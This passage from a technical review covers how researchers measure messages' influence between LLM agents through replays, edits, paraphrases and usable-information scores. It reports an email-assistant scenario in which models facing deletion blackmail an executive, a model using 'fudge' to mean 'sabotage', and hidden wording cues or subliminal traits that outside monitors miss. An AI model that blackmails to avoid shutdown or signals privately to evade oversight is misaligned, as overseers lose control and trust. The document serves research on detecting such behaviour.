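A second set of replays paired each of the two standard messages, one cooperative and one selfish, with a last move by the partner of either A or B. The receiver's own last move was always A. The table shows how many points the selfish message added to expected switching, compared with the cooperative one.

| Partner's last move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
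|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.20 | 39.79 | 11.90 | 19.91 |
| B | −3.64 | −0.80 | −24.32 | −12.70 |
| Half the difference between the rows | 3.42 | 20.29 | 18.11 | 16.31 |

After the partner had played A, the selfish announcement made every model less steady. After it had played B, the selfish announcement made Gemma and Granite much steadier than the cooperative one did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A is the cooperative move, so these two models were steadier when the partner's words matched its last action. A and B have different strategic meanings in the other games, so this interpretation may not hold for all of them.

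The difference between the rows shows that the effect of a message depended on the partner's behaviour. An experimenter who saw only the average of the effects after A and B on Qwen, −0.22, might conclude that the choice of message did not matter.

These replays vary the message's content while keeping its source the same and always including a message. However, each intention appeared in only one wording, so ruling out a reaction to particular phrases would require testing a few paraphrases of both sentences. Because the outcome is again expected switching, the replays show that the receivers used the message together with the history, but not which action the message favoured.

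### Credibility, logic and emotion

Ko and colleagues also tested rhetorical style. Three of the five peers argued for a wrong answer, either neutrally or in one of three styles. In the credibility style, they presented themselves as experienced and trustworthy experts. In the logic style, they gave structured reasoning with data, facts or references. In the emotion style, they used vivid language meant to stir feelings.

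Three adversaries did no more damage to the 7B receiver's accuracy when they used a persuasive style than when they wrote neutrally, and its accuracy was sometimes slightly higher. The 14B receiver was more sensitive to style. On MMLU-Pro, credibility and logic were the most damaging styles in every subject group. On the stereotype questions, all three styles lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points when the passage lacked the evidence needed to answer, but had no effect when the passage contained the answer. Length harmed the same model only when the passage contained the answer, so susceptibility to style and susceptibility to length are probably separate weaknesses.

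The edit is meant to change only the wording, but it also changes the content. The adversaries wrote new arguments in each style, and an instruction to cite data may lead them to invent some. The credibility style adds claims about the message's source. The emotional style comes closest to changing only the wording. A cleaner test would rewrite one argument in each tone and check that the versions entail one another.

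Length is less of a problem here than in many tests of style. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) warns that prompting a model for different persuasive styles substantially changes how much it writes. In the tests with five peers, the styles differed in length by only about five words.

In one worked example on emotion, a passage described a woman comforting a friend while a man stood by uncomfortably, and the question was who had failed to show compassion. Three neutral peers correctly named the man, but two emotional peers named the woman, and the receiver agreed with them. Ko and colleagues attribute this to evocative language, but the receiver said the two had offered a more nuanced view of compassion, which is a reason based on content. This explanation is weak evidence either way, because the prompt asked for the answer before the reason.

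The credibility style had a strong effect, whereas a professor's title hardly affected Qwen or Llama in the debates. Differences in the setup may explain this. Besides mentioning a title, the adversaries could claim experience and reliability, which are closer to a track record, and three of them addressed a larger model.

Another test, called "perceived expertise", varied which model wrote the adversaries' arguments. When a more capable model wrote them, the 7B receiver's accuracy on the stereotype questions fell from 75.0% to 69.7%. The prompt did not identify the model that wrote the arguments, so the receiver could only have reacted to their content and wording.

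### When trusting a source or a long argument is reasonable

Many of these responses may not be errors. People sensibly give more weight to someone who has usually been right, and a longer argument often contains more reasons. Batra and colleagues caution that a change of stance does not establish harmful conformity.

For track record, the objection is strong. On a question with two options, a peer that is right with probability *r* should move a receiver that has no other way to judge the peer's argument by

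log(*r* / (1 − *r*)).

If a peer is right 80% of the time, a receiver should shift 1.39 logits towards its answer, and if the peer is right 20% of the time, the receiver should shift the same amount away from it. The debating models moved in these directions. If "strong" and "poor" records stand for accuracies equally far above and below one half, Qwen's difference of 0.560 logits between them corresponds to treating the peers as right 57% and 43% of the time, and Gemma's difference of 1.905 corresponds to 72% and 28%. Neither model seems to defer blindly, and a receiver that can assess the argument itself has less need of the peer's record. Because the experimenters invented the records, the results cannot show whether relying on them would have improved accuracy.

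The objection is much weaker for the "own" label. The debaters were copies of one model answering the same question, so the label gave no information about which text was more likely to be right, yet it still doubled or tripled the odds.

A receiver might have learned from ordinary text that longer arguments tend to be better supported. That would explain its response to padding but would not justify it, because blank tokens contain no support. The three-paragraph arguments are harder to judge, because on a difficult exam question a receiver may reasonably give some weight to detailed claims that it cannot check, even if they turn out to be false. When the passage it is given contains the answer, the receiver can check the claims, so the 14B model's loss of ten points there is an error.

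The results for whole groups also tell against the view that the debaters were simply weighing evidence well. Compared with a majority vote taken before the debate, three rounds of discussion raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 on Llama, where the interval includes zero. Compared with solitary thinking, debate raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 points on Qwen, 7.4 on Llama and 3.6 on Gemma. Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters,

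*n*<sub>eff</sub> = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. It equals 3 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, against 1.70 to 2.10 without communication. A receiver that counts a peer's agreement as fresh evidence in the later rounds is largely counting its own earlier opinion again.

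Zhao and colleagues reduced persuasion with a prompt that told the receiver to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims, but they acknowledge that such a prompt can also suppress useful changes of mind. Their main test could not measure this, because the receiver always started with the right answer and every persuader argued for a wrong one. A fairer test would include receivers that start out wrong and peers that are right.

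How an agent should reasonably respond to a cue depends on how well the cue predicts the truth where the agent works. An executor that gives extra weight to messages labelled as the planner's behaves sensibly as long as the software controls the label. If other agents can write "from the planner" into their own text, they can use that extra weight to redirect the deployment.

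## Unstated cues: when wording means more to the receiver than to others

An unstated cue can be as slight as the planner's habit of writing "Deploy" when it has checked the ticket and "Put" when it has not. The habit is unintentional, and an outside reader would treat the two verbs as synonyms, but an executor that has learned the pattern can infer fairly reliably whether the planner has checked the ticket.

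### How a receiver could learn such a cue

Joint training can make wording mean more to the receiver than to others. If developers train the planner and executor together and reward them only for good deployments, the training will strengthen any regularity in the planner's wording that helps the executor, whatever the words ordinarily mean. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites earlier work in which small language models trained together on description games shifted the meanings of ordinary words. Meanings can also shift within a single model. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI's o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning.

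A shared history can have the same effect without any training. If the executor's prompt contains fifty earlier messages and their results, and deployments went wrong more often after "Put", the executor can pick up the pattern. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with a shared history read more into ordinary wording than an outsider could, and that rewording weakened this effect but did not always remove it.

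Copies of one model may need neither, because they share habits of phrasing. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a model's instructions leave model-specific traces in unrelated text. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B to have some trait, such as loving an animal, and had it write number sequences. They then replaced the instruction with a steering vector that imitated it, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The vector made Qwen better at predicting its own sequences. The corresponding vectors in a different model, OLMo-3-7B, made it worse at predicting Qwen's sequences. But Blank and colleagues supplied the right vector themselves, so the result does not show that a copy would notice the trait just by reading.

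### Information that only some readers can use

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable tells about another, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. By that measure an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, since an unlimited reader could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead define information relative to a set *V* of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. If *X* is the message and *Y* is what the reader wants to know, the reader's remaining uncertainty is

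*H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *X*) = inf<sub>*f*∈*V*</sub> E[−log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*)],

where *f*[*X*](*Y*) is the probability that rule *f* gives to the truth after reading *X*. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no message:

*I<sub>V</sub>*(*X* → *Y*) = *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*) − *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *X*).

When *V* contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's measure. For narrower sets, processing a text can increase the usable information, as decryption does.

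In the server example, let *Y* be whether the planner has checked the ticket, and suppose it does so half the time. The planner writes "Deploy" in 90% of the cases where it has checked and "Put" in 90% of the others. Without a message, the uncertainty about *Y* is 1 bit. An executor that knows the pattern assigns the truth a probability of 0.9 nine times in ten and 0.1 otherwise, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The verb therefore gives this executor 0.53 bits of information about *Y*, but gives none to a stranger who treats the verbs as synonyms.

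The choice of *V* matters because the definition credits a reader with the best rule in the set. If the stranger's set includes "Deploy means checked", the stranger also scores 0.53 bits. To represent a reader who has not learned the pattern, *V* should contain only the predictions that reader already makes, plus the option of ignoring the message. If an experimenter first trains the outside model on labelled messages, the score measures what a stranger could learn rather than what a stranger understands now. That would still interest a supervisor who wants to build a monitor.

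A single message can mislead even a well-informed reader. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for individual cases, which is negative when the reader would have predicted better without the text. The executor gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, when the planner writes "Deploy" after checking, but loses 2.32 bits when the planner writes it without having checked.

To isolate the cue, the experimenter also has to subtract whatever the stated content reveals. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional form of the measure for what one variable adds to another. With *C* as the stated content, the wording adds

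*H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *C*) − *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *C*, *X*).

"Deploy the update to the test server" and "Put the update on the test server" have the same content, so all 0.53 bits come from the wording. If the number of bits from wording is well above zero for the usual receiver and close to zero for a capable outsider, the message carries a cue that the outsider misses.

The experimenter can estimate these quantities by asking each reader how likely it is that the planner checked the ticket, then scoring the answers against the planner's logs. The experimenter should also compare actions, since an executor might respond to a cue without being able to report it.

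### Giving the same message to different readers

A paraphrase test on the usual receiver shows whether wording affects that receiver, but not whether it affects other readers. A matching test gives the original and reworded messages to the usual receiver, to the same model without its history, and to a different model. The table shows how to interpret the results, where "yes" means that rewording changed that reader's action by more than the baseline.

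| Usual receiver | Same model, no history | Different model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The receiver learned a cue from its history |
| Yes | Yes | No | The cue comes from training or from habits the copies share |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The rewording lost a fact, or the models share a sensitivity to wording |
| No | Yes | Yes | The history helps the receiver interpret unfamiliar wording |
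| No | No | No | The test found no cue in the wording |

When both copies react and the different model does not, testing a version of the receiver from before any joint training can help explain why. If that version also reacts, the copies probably share a response that predates the training.

Removing the history removes more than the cue. The copy may then lack the information that "blue" means the test server, or it may fall back on a default behavior that rewording wouldn't change. A better comparison uses a history of the same length and format, with any agreed terms left in, from a planner whose verbs follow no pattern. All the readers should also get a value swap, such as "live" for "test", because a reader that does not respond to it is not a useful comparison.

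The outside model may also miss what the receiver picks up because it is weaker. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that reasoning can look coherent at each step and still skip something that only a strong model can fill in. The outside model should therefore be at least as capable as the receiver, and should do as well on questions about what the message plainly states.

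### What rewording cannot remove

Suppose the planner chooses the test server only for updates that the ticket marks as risky. An executor that has learned this can infer from "Deploy the update to the test server" that the update is risky. An outsider who does not know the planner's policy would not guess this, because the message does not mention risk. But every faithful paraphrase still names the test server, so the executor can still infer the risk.

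A better paraphraser would not remove this logical limit, because a reader that can recover the stated content from the reworded message can also recover anything it could infer from that content. Removing that information would require changing the message's meaning. Even a row of three "no"s in the table is therefore evidence only about wording. The same applies to paraphrase tests for hidden reasoning.

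An experimenter can look for such cues by comparing how well different readers predict the risk from the original message alone. If the usual receiver does much better than an equally capable outsider, and paraphrasing the message does not narrow the gap, the receiver is probably inferring the risk from the content. In that case, telling the outsider about the planner's policy should close the gap.

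### Language drift in separately trained models

Sullivan and Koller studied how a model's written reasoning can move away from ordinary language. Reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR) rewards a model for correct final answers and puts no direct pressure on the reasoning before them. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model to imitate written solutions. They define language drift for a model π as

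LD(π) = E<sub>*x*</sub>[*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P*(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))],

where *P* is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt *x*. They prove that this quantity has no upper limit under RLVR but does have one under supervised fine-tuning. They also prove that whatever cap a developer puts on drift, a looser cap would allow a higher reward.

The second theorem does not establish that a model must write obscurely to score well. If a model wrote exactly the reasoning people write but always finished with the right answer, it would give zero probability to the wrong answers that people sometimes give. Its drift would be infinite, even though anyone could read its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this still counts as drift.

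To test legibility directly, they trained Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning, using five random seeds for each model and method. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points and asked three small models from outside the experiment to guess the answer it would reach, without showing them the question. They then repeated the test using readers with the same base model and training method as the writer but a different seed. The table gives the area between the two methods' legibility curves. A negative figure means that reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning.

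| Readers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Outside models, writers matched for accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Same model, other seeds | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Same model, other seeds, matched for accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR were harder to understand than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, both for outsiders and for their own siblings, so the siblings had not developed a shared dialect. With Qwen, outsiders could follow the reasoning about equally well after either method, but siblings understood one another better after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Qwen already being able to solve many of the problems. About two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to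 discover new behaviour.

In one Llama example, grooming a dog costs $100 before a 30% discount. The RLVR model wrote that the dog cost $100, then that the dog cost $70 after the discount, and finally gave $70 as the price of the grooming. The answer is right, but the model used "the cost of the dog" to mean the cost of grooming it, a meaning that the question does not support.

This could be a private usage or just careless writing, and the experiment cannot fully separate them. Sullivan and Koller measured the probability each model gave its own answer after only part of its reasoning, but the model could see the question, which the other readers could not. If the question were hidden from all of them and a model read its own text much better than its siblings did, that would suggest the wording meant more to it. If it did equally badly, the text would just be less clear. The models were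 also very small, and GSM8K was the only dataset. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that two agents share a dialect just because they started from the same base model.

### Certifying shared terms

Agents can also differ over what a message plainly states. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of a policy agent that tells another agent to "flag high-risk cases", where one takes "high-risk" to cover any concern and the other only severe ones. Their protocol tests terms before the agents rely on them:

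1. Show both agents the same events and ask whether a term applies to each. They may answer yes, no or neutral.
2. Record the answers in a public ledger.
3. Among events where neither agent was neutral, count how often they contradicted each other.
4. Certify the term if the upper confidence bound on the contradiction rate is below a chosen threshold and the agents were both decided often enough.
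5. Allow only certified terms in decisions that require agreement.

For instance, with 2 contradictions in 100 comparisons, the one-sided 95% bound is 5.9%, so the term would pass a threshold of 6% but not 5%.

In simulations with six colour terms, the restriction cut disagreement from 7.4% to 2.1% when the agents differed on some terms, and from 40.7% to 1.8% when their usage was random. The paper reports these as reductions of 72% and 96%. The larger reduction had a major drawback, because the protocol certified no terms in 95 of the 100 random runs. When the simulated agents' usage changed after certification, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting removed the affected term and brought the rate back to about 2%.

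Schoenegger and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B to moderate content by different standards. Of six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, and disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6%. With two terms and 50 evaluation events, 2.6% represents very few contradictions.

Certification finds terms that two agents use differently, but a private meaning they share would pass because they would agree on every event. Adding an outside reader to the test could expose it, and the public ledger makes that practical. The protocol would also miss the cue in the planner's verbs. Both agents could apply "deploy" and "put" to exactly the same events, while the planner's choice of verb still revealed whether it had checked the ticket. The protocol tests single terms, so agents that agree on "high" and on "risk" may still disagree on "high-risk". It also assumes that the agents answer honestly.

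### Subliminal learning is a different route

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait by training on text unrelated to that trait. In the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), as described in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote number sequences. A student copy trained on them chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Gisler and colleagues found a similar effect with paraphrases. When they trained GPT-4.1 nano on a dolphin-loving copy's faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences, its preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher than after training on a neutral copy's paraphrases. The difference was 18.1 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins.

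The trait passes because training changes the student's weights. Reading a message does not change an executor's weights, so these results are not evidence that it could pick up the planner's preferences from a list of numbers. Ordinary inspection of the numbers shows very little. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), a simple classifier barely distinguished a panda-loving teacher's sequences from neutral ones, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.50.

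The right method can still recover the information from the numbers. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would make Qwen2.5-7B most likely to produce the teacher's numbers. Their method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. GPT-5.4-mini, which proposed instructions after seeing examples of the data, failed in all 20 of its attempts. Six other search methods that used Qwen's internal gradients also failed every time, so access to the right model was not enough by itself.

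Subliminal learning is also less dependable than the owl result suggests. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller one in Gemma3-4B and almost none in Ministral-8B. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that, in the open models they tested, the effect depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Rewording is not a reliable defence where the effect occurs. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the prompts in the training data, and the trait was still passed on in many of their tests.

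For a system of agents, the risk arises if developers later fine-tune the executor on logs of the planner's messages. Replaying the executor's earlier decisions would not reveal it, because replays leave the weights unchanged. The developers would have to compare the executor's behaviour before and after the training, and ideally also compare it with that of a second copy trained on a neutral planner's messages.

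## When an edit test gives the wrong answer

Editing a message can leave the executor's choice unchanged even though the executor read the original and would have relied on it. An edit can also change the choice for reasons unrelated to the planner's instruction. Comparing the result with a matched baseline reveals only some of these errors.

### When the receiver already has the fact

Suppose the ticket marks an update as risky, the planner writes "Deploy the update to the test server", and the executor can see both. Either is enough to make the executor use the test server. If the experimenter deletes only one of them, the executor still uses the test server, so even a careful test of either one would find no effect.

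The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a standard philosophical version of this problem. Two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds fire. If the first had not fired, the second would have, and the dictator would have died anyway. The first assassin clearly caused the death, yet the death did not depend on that assassin's action. David Lewis, who had defined causation through such dependence, handled the case by tracing a chain of events. Once the first bullet is in the air, the second assassin has stood down, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Lewis set aside cases in which both shots hit together, because people have no clear intuitions about them. An executor with both a ticket and a message could be in either situation, and its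 written reasoning is poor evidence of the intermediate steps, since a model may write its reasons after settling on an answer.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes the same point about experiments on the internals of neural networks. Changing one component at a time systematically misses causes that are each sufficient alone. The remedy is to vary both sources. These invented figures show how many times in 100 the executor picks the test server:

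| | Ticket visible | Ticket removed |
|---|---|---|
| Message shown | 97 | 95 |
| Message removed | 96 | 55 |

The message adds 1 point when the ticket is visible and 40 when it is not, so the executor can read and follow the planner. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides credit in such cases using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Here the message gets (40 + 1)/2 = 20.5 points and the ticket gets 21.5. This divides the 42 points fairly, but it does not show which source the executor used when it had both. A value swap with the ticket still visible shows which source the executor follows when the two disagree, which is a more practical question.

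Gong and colleagues crossed evidence with messages in this way for five receivers and five sets of questions. If τ is accuracy with the message minus accuracy without it, the interaction is

Γ = τ(no evidence) − τ(with evidence).

Γ was positive in all 25 combinations. When receivers had evidence, the average value of a message was close to zero because the help from correct messages and the harm from wrong ones nearly cancelled, rather than because receivers ignored them. In 2,667 cases, a receiver could answer correctly alone, but in 297 of these (11.1%) it gave a wrong answer after reading the message. A near-zero average can therefore come from redundancy or from cancellation. To find out which, an experimenter has to sort the messages by what they recommend or reverse the messages' conclusions.

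### Receivers that return to their own evidence

Redundancy can also be partial. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, three agents in turn judged each of 32 recall cases on a seven-point scale, rescaled to run from −1 (strongly oppose the recall) to +1. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every agent had the same Wikipedia material and official Facebook posts, but only the first also saw ten real comments from the social network Threads, mostly in favour of recall. Each agent then passed its stance, its confidence and a written reason to the next.

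The first agent's stance moved 0.171 towards recall, the second's 0.105 and the third's 0.078, compared with matching chains in which no agent saw the comments. The experimenters then changed what the agents passed on. The table shows how far the second and third agents ended up from the stance they took on the evidence alone.

| What each agent passed on | Later agents' drift |
|---|---|
| Stance, confidence and reason | +0.097 |
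| Reason only | +0.067 |
| Stance and confidence only | +0.021 |

An experimenter who edited only the stated number would probably find little effect and might wrongly conclude that receivers ignored their predecessors, when most of the influence came from the reason. A reason can also state a conclusion or use loaded words, so its influence doesn't show that the arguments persuaded anyone. The stripped-down handoffs had no matching chains without comments, so their drift may include changes that any handoff would cause.

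In 366 of 576 handoffs, the receiver got a stance that differed from its own evidence-based one. It kept the sender's stance in 58% of these cases and moved off it in 42%, including 22% where it landed exactly on its own judgement. On average, it moved 24% of the way from the sender's stance to its own. The correction grew more slowly than the disagreement, from 0.128 when the two stances were one step apart (0.33 on the rescaled scale) to 0.222 when they were three or more steps apart (at least 1). Receivers kept the sender's stance more often when the sender was the same model (76%) than when it was a different one (53%).

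The prompt encouraged this behaviour by describing the earlier judgement as "for reference only" and telling the receiver to form its own. An executor told to obey the planner would probably return to its own view less often. The study also used a single random seed, and its results do not rule out that receivers were moving towards each model's usual stance rather than towards the evidence for the case. It would be useful for edit tests to copy the study's practice of recording what the receiver decides without a message, which shows which decision its other evidence favours.

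### Text the sender would not have written

An edit test can understate how closely an executor follows the planner's ordinary messages if the edited message contradicts earlier ones. For example, the planner may have told the executor all morning that the live server is under maintenance when the experimenter changes the planner's latest message to "Deploy the update to the live server, not the test one." An executor that notices the contradiction may stay with the test server or ask for confirmation. A sudden change of style could have the same result.

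*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence on the size of this error from edits to models' own reasoning. It covers four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. In one scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it is about to be wiped and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some runs end in blackmail. The experimenters added to the model's reasoning a sentence that might deter this, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern. Some of these sentences were artificial, meaning handwritten or taken from another model or a different run of the same model. To get natural ones, they had the model continue its reasoning from that point many times and kept continuations with the intended meaning.

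Most of the artificial sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. The natural ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The difference was smaller in the text just after the insertion, where 24.5% to 27.6% of artificial sentences had no effect, against 11.4% of natural ones. Part of the gap may come from content, because a sentence written for that exact point can be more specific than a stock one. The gap may also be smaller for messages, because an executor normally receives messages written by somebody else.

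For messages, the equivalent remedy is to have the planner write a new one:

1. Restore the planner to the moment before it wrote the message.
2. Change the fact behind the instruction in the planner's prompt, for instance by removing the ticket's risk mark.
3. Have the planner write many fresh messages with the changed ticket, and many with the original one.
4. Give each message to the executor, keep the rest of its prompt fixed, and compare its actions.

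If the executor can also see the ticket, it will see a conflict again, so the experimenter should repeat the test with the ticket hidden from it.

The method is less precise because a fresh message may differ from the original in its reasons, tone and length as well as in the server it names. The test therefore measures the effect of everything the planner would have written differently, and questions about particular words still require swaps and paraphrases. Fresh drafts also take more computation, which Macar and colleagues, who drew 100 continuations per sentence, call their main limitation. An experimenter who left the ticket alone and waited for the planner to name the live server by chance might need far more drafts. If one draft in 20 named it, 100 usable messages would take about 2,000 drafts, and many of those messages might come from runs in which the planner had misread the ticket.

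*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out a further weakness of redrawing messages from an unchanged prompt. If the planner always gives the same instruction, every redraw repeats it, and the measured effect is zero however much the executor relies on the instruction. Experimenters should therefore report how often the redrawn messages differed from the original, and change the information given to the planner if they rarely differed.

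### Traces of the editor

A model that edits a message tends to change more than the experimenter asked for. For example, if the planner's messages contain typos, the editor may correct them while it swaps the servers. An executor that gives more weight to messages without typos would react to both changes, and the measured effect of the swap would include the effect of the corrections.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, worked out a correction for tests of reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. They rewrite a text to change one attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. For the planner's message *m*, which names the test server, let *E*<sub>live</sub> and *E*<sub>test</sub> be the editor's rewrites towards each server, and let *f* be the executor's log-odds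 of using the live one. The estimate is

*f*(*E*<sub>live</sub>(*m*)) − *f*(*E*<sub>test</sub>(*E*<sub>live</sub>(*m*))).

The editor has corrected the spelling in both messages, so the correction cancels out.

To test this, Reber and colleagues added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's score. They knew the true effect should be about zero. When GPT-4o rewrote the openings, it also corrected the errors without being asked. One review scored −7.6 originally, −5.6 after the first rewrite and −5.6 after the second. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the errors became more common, while the double-rewrite estimate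 stayed near zero.

The proof that the method works rests on two assumptions. The first is that the editor's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. An editor that added "please double-check" only when naming the live server would violate this assumption. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some reason for concern, since a GPT-5-mini judge gave direct rewrites an average quality of 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute but 7.97 when they removed one. The second assumption is that side effects add to the attribute's effect without changing it. This would fail if the executor tolerated sloppy spelling in orders to use the test server but stopped to check a sloppy order to use the live one.

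The second rewrite also has to pass the usual checks of meaning. The test measures how the executor responds to messages in the editor's style, which may differ from how it responds to messages in the planner's own style. Cost is a smaller problem, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

*VoirDire* (2026), which corrects biases in panels of models that grade answers, derives a limit on how much faulty rewrites can distort its estimate of what biases the graders. The error in that estimate is at most twice the rewriting error divided by the strength of the real signal. This suggests that rewrites need not be perfect, but that an error small enough to ignore when measuring a strong effect can hide a weak one.

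### Effects that fade or spread

A replay ends at the executor's next action, and an edit's effect on that action may not predict its effect on the outcome. In the recall chains, the comments' influence had shrunk by 54% two handoffs later. In the repeated games, by contrast, deleting the latest message hardly affected Granite, although a whole game of messages made it far steadier. Errors can also take time to show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between a failure's origin and its first visible symptom. In 26 of the runs, a second, independent fault also reached the failure, as in the case where both assassins' shots hit, so correcting the first fault would not necessarily have saved the task.

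Rerunning an agent after an edit captures the edit's later effects, but the agent soon faces different situations than it did in the original run. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), the experimenters removed a web-browsing agent's chosen action from its list of options. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28.1% of the time. Once the runs diverge like this, comparing their later steps one by one reveals little about the edit.

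A compromise is to let one party respond afresh and hold the other's later messages fixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 237 conversations in which five models had done worse than when they received the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged.", replayed the user's later messages unchanged, and had the model write its later replies again. The final score stayed the same after 57.6% of these edits, rose after 31.5% and fell after 10.8%. The edited reply's distance from the end made almost no difference. The experimenters chose conversations that had gone badly, so scores had more room to rise than to fall. The design also ignores that the user might have asked something else after a different reply. Holding the planner's later messages fixed in the same way would prevent it from noticing a bad deployment and correcting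 it.

Whichever design the experimenter uses, the control should be a rerun with the original message, not the original log. Mahale shows why with a four-step chain in which an early step has no influence and a later one decides most of the outcome. Redoing either step and everything after it, then comparing the average result with the logged one, gives the same apparent effect of −0.50, because redoing the early step also resamples the later one. *ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids this error by running the original and replacement actions five times each from the same point and subtracting one success rate from the other. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* reduces noise further by generating everything before the first edited speech once and sharing it between the edited and control reruns.

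Even a properly controlled rerun can miss a message's influence if two of the message's effects cancel out. Suppose the edited message leads one agent to send the update to the live server, and a checking agent then moves it back to the test server. The final state is unchanged, although the edit changed what both agents did. Recording each agent's action as well as the final state would reveal this. Forcing the checker to repeat its original action would also expose the message's direct effect, but it may produce a sequence that the system would rarely produce on its own.

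### Understanding without following

The executor may also understand an edited message and reasonably decline to follow it. If the edited instruction is to use the live server, but a tool result shows that customers are making payments there, staying on the test server is good judgement. The log would look the same if the executor had not read the message or had misread a "not".

The experimenter can check for a misunderstanding by asking the executor to restate the message in a separate replay, where the question cannot affect the original decision. If the restatement is correct, the experimenter can then remove the likely reason for declining, here the tool result about payments. If the executor now switches to the live server, it had probably understood the message and given the customers priority. If it still does not switch, the experimenter can change the source label to test for distrust.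 Gong and colleagues relabelled a teammate's message as an "unverified tool output", or removed the label. On HotpotQA, neither change made a detectable difference to how often wrong messages overturned right answers, so deference to a teammate was not the explanation there. Letting the executor refuse and give a reason also helps, since an executor that must pick a server cannot object.

Asking an executor to restate a message draws its attention to the message, so an executor that skipped the message when acting may still restate it correctly. A correct restatement shows that the executor can understand the message, but not that it did so before it acted.

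A message can also influence a receiver through something a restatement would leave out. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, only 4.9% of the reasons written by agents that had seen the comments restated a specific claim from them. The agents that restated nothing still moved by 0.147 towards recall, and the exposed agents' reasons became more negative in tone. These agents were explaining their own stance, and might have summarised the comments accurately if asked. But a summary of the claims would not have revealed the influence, which seems to have come largely from tone.
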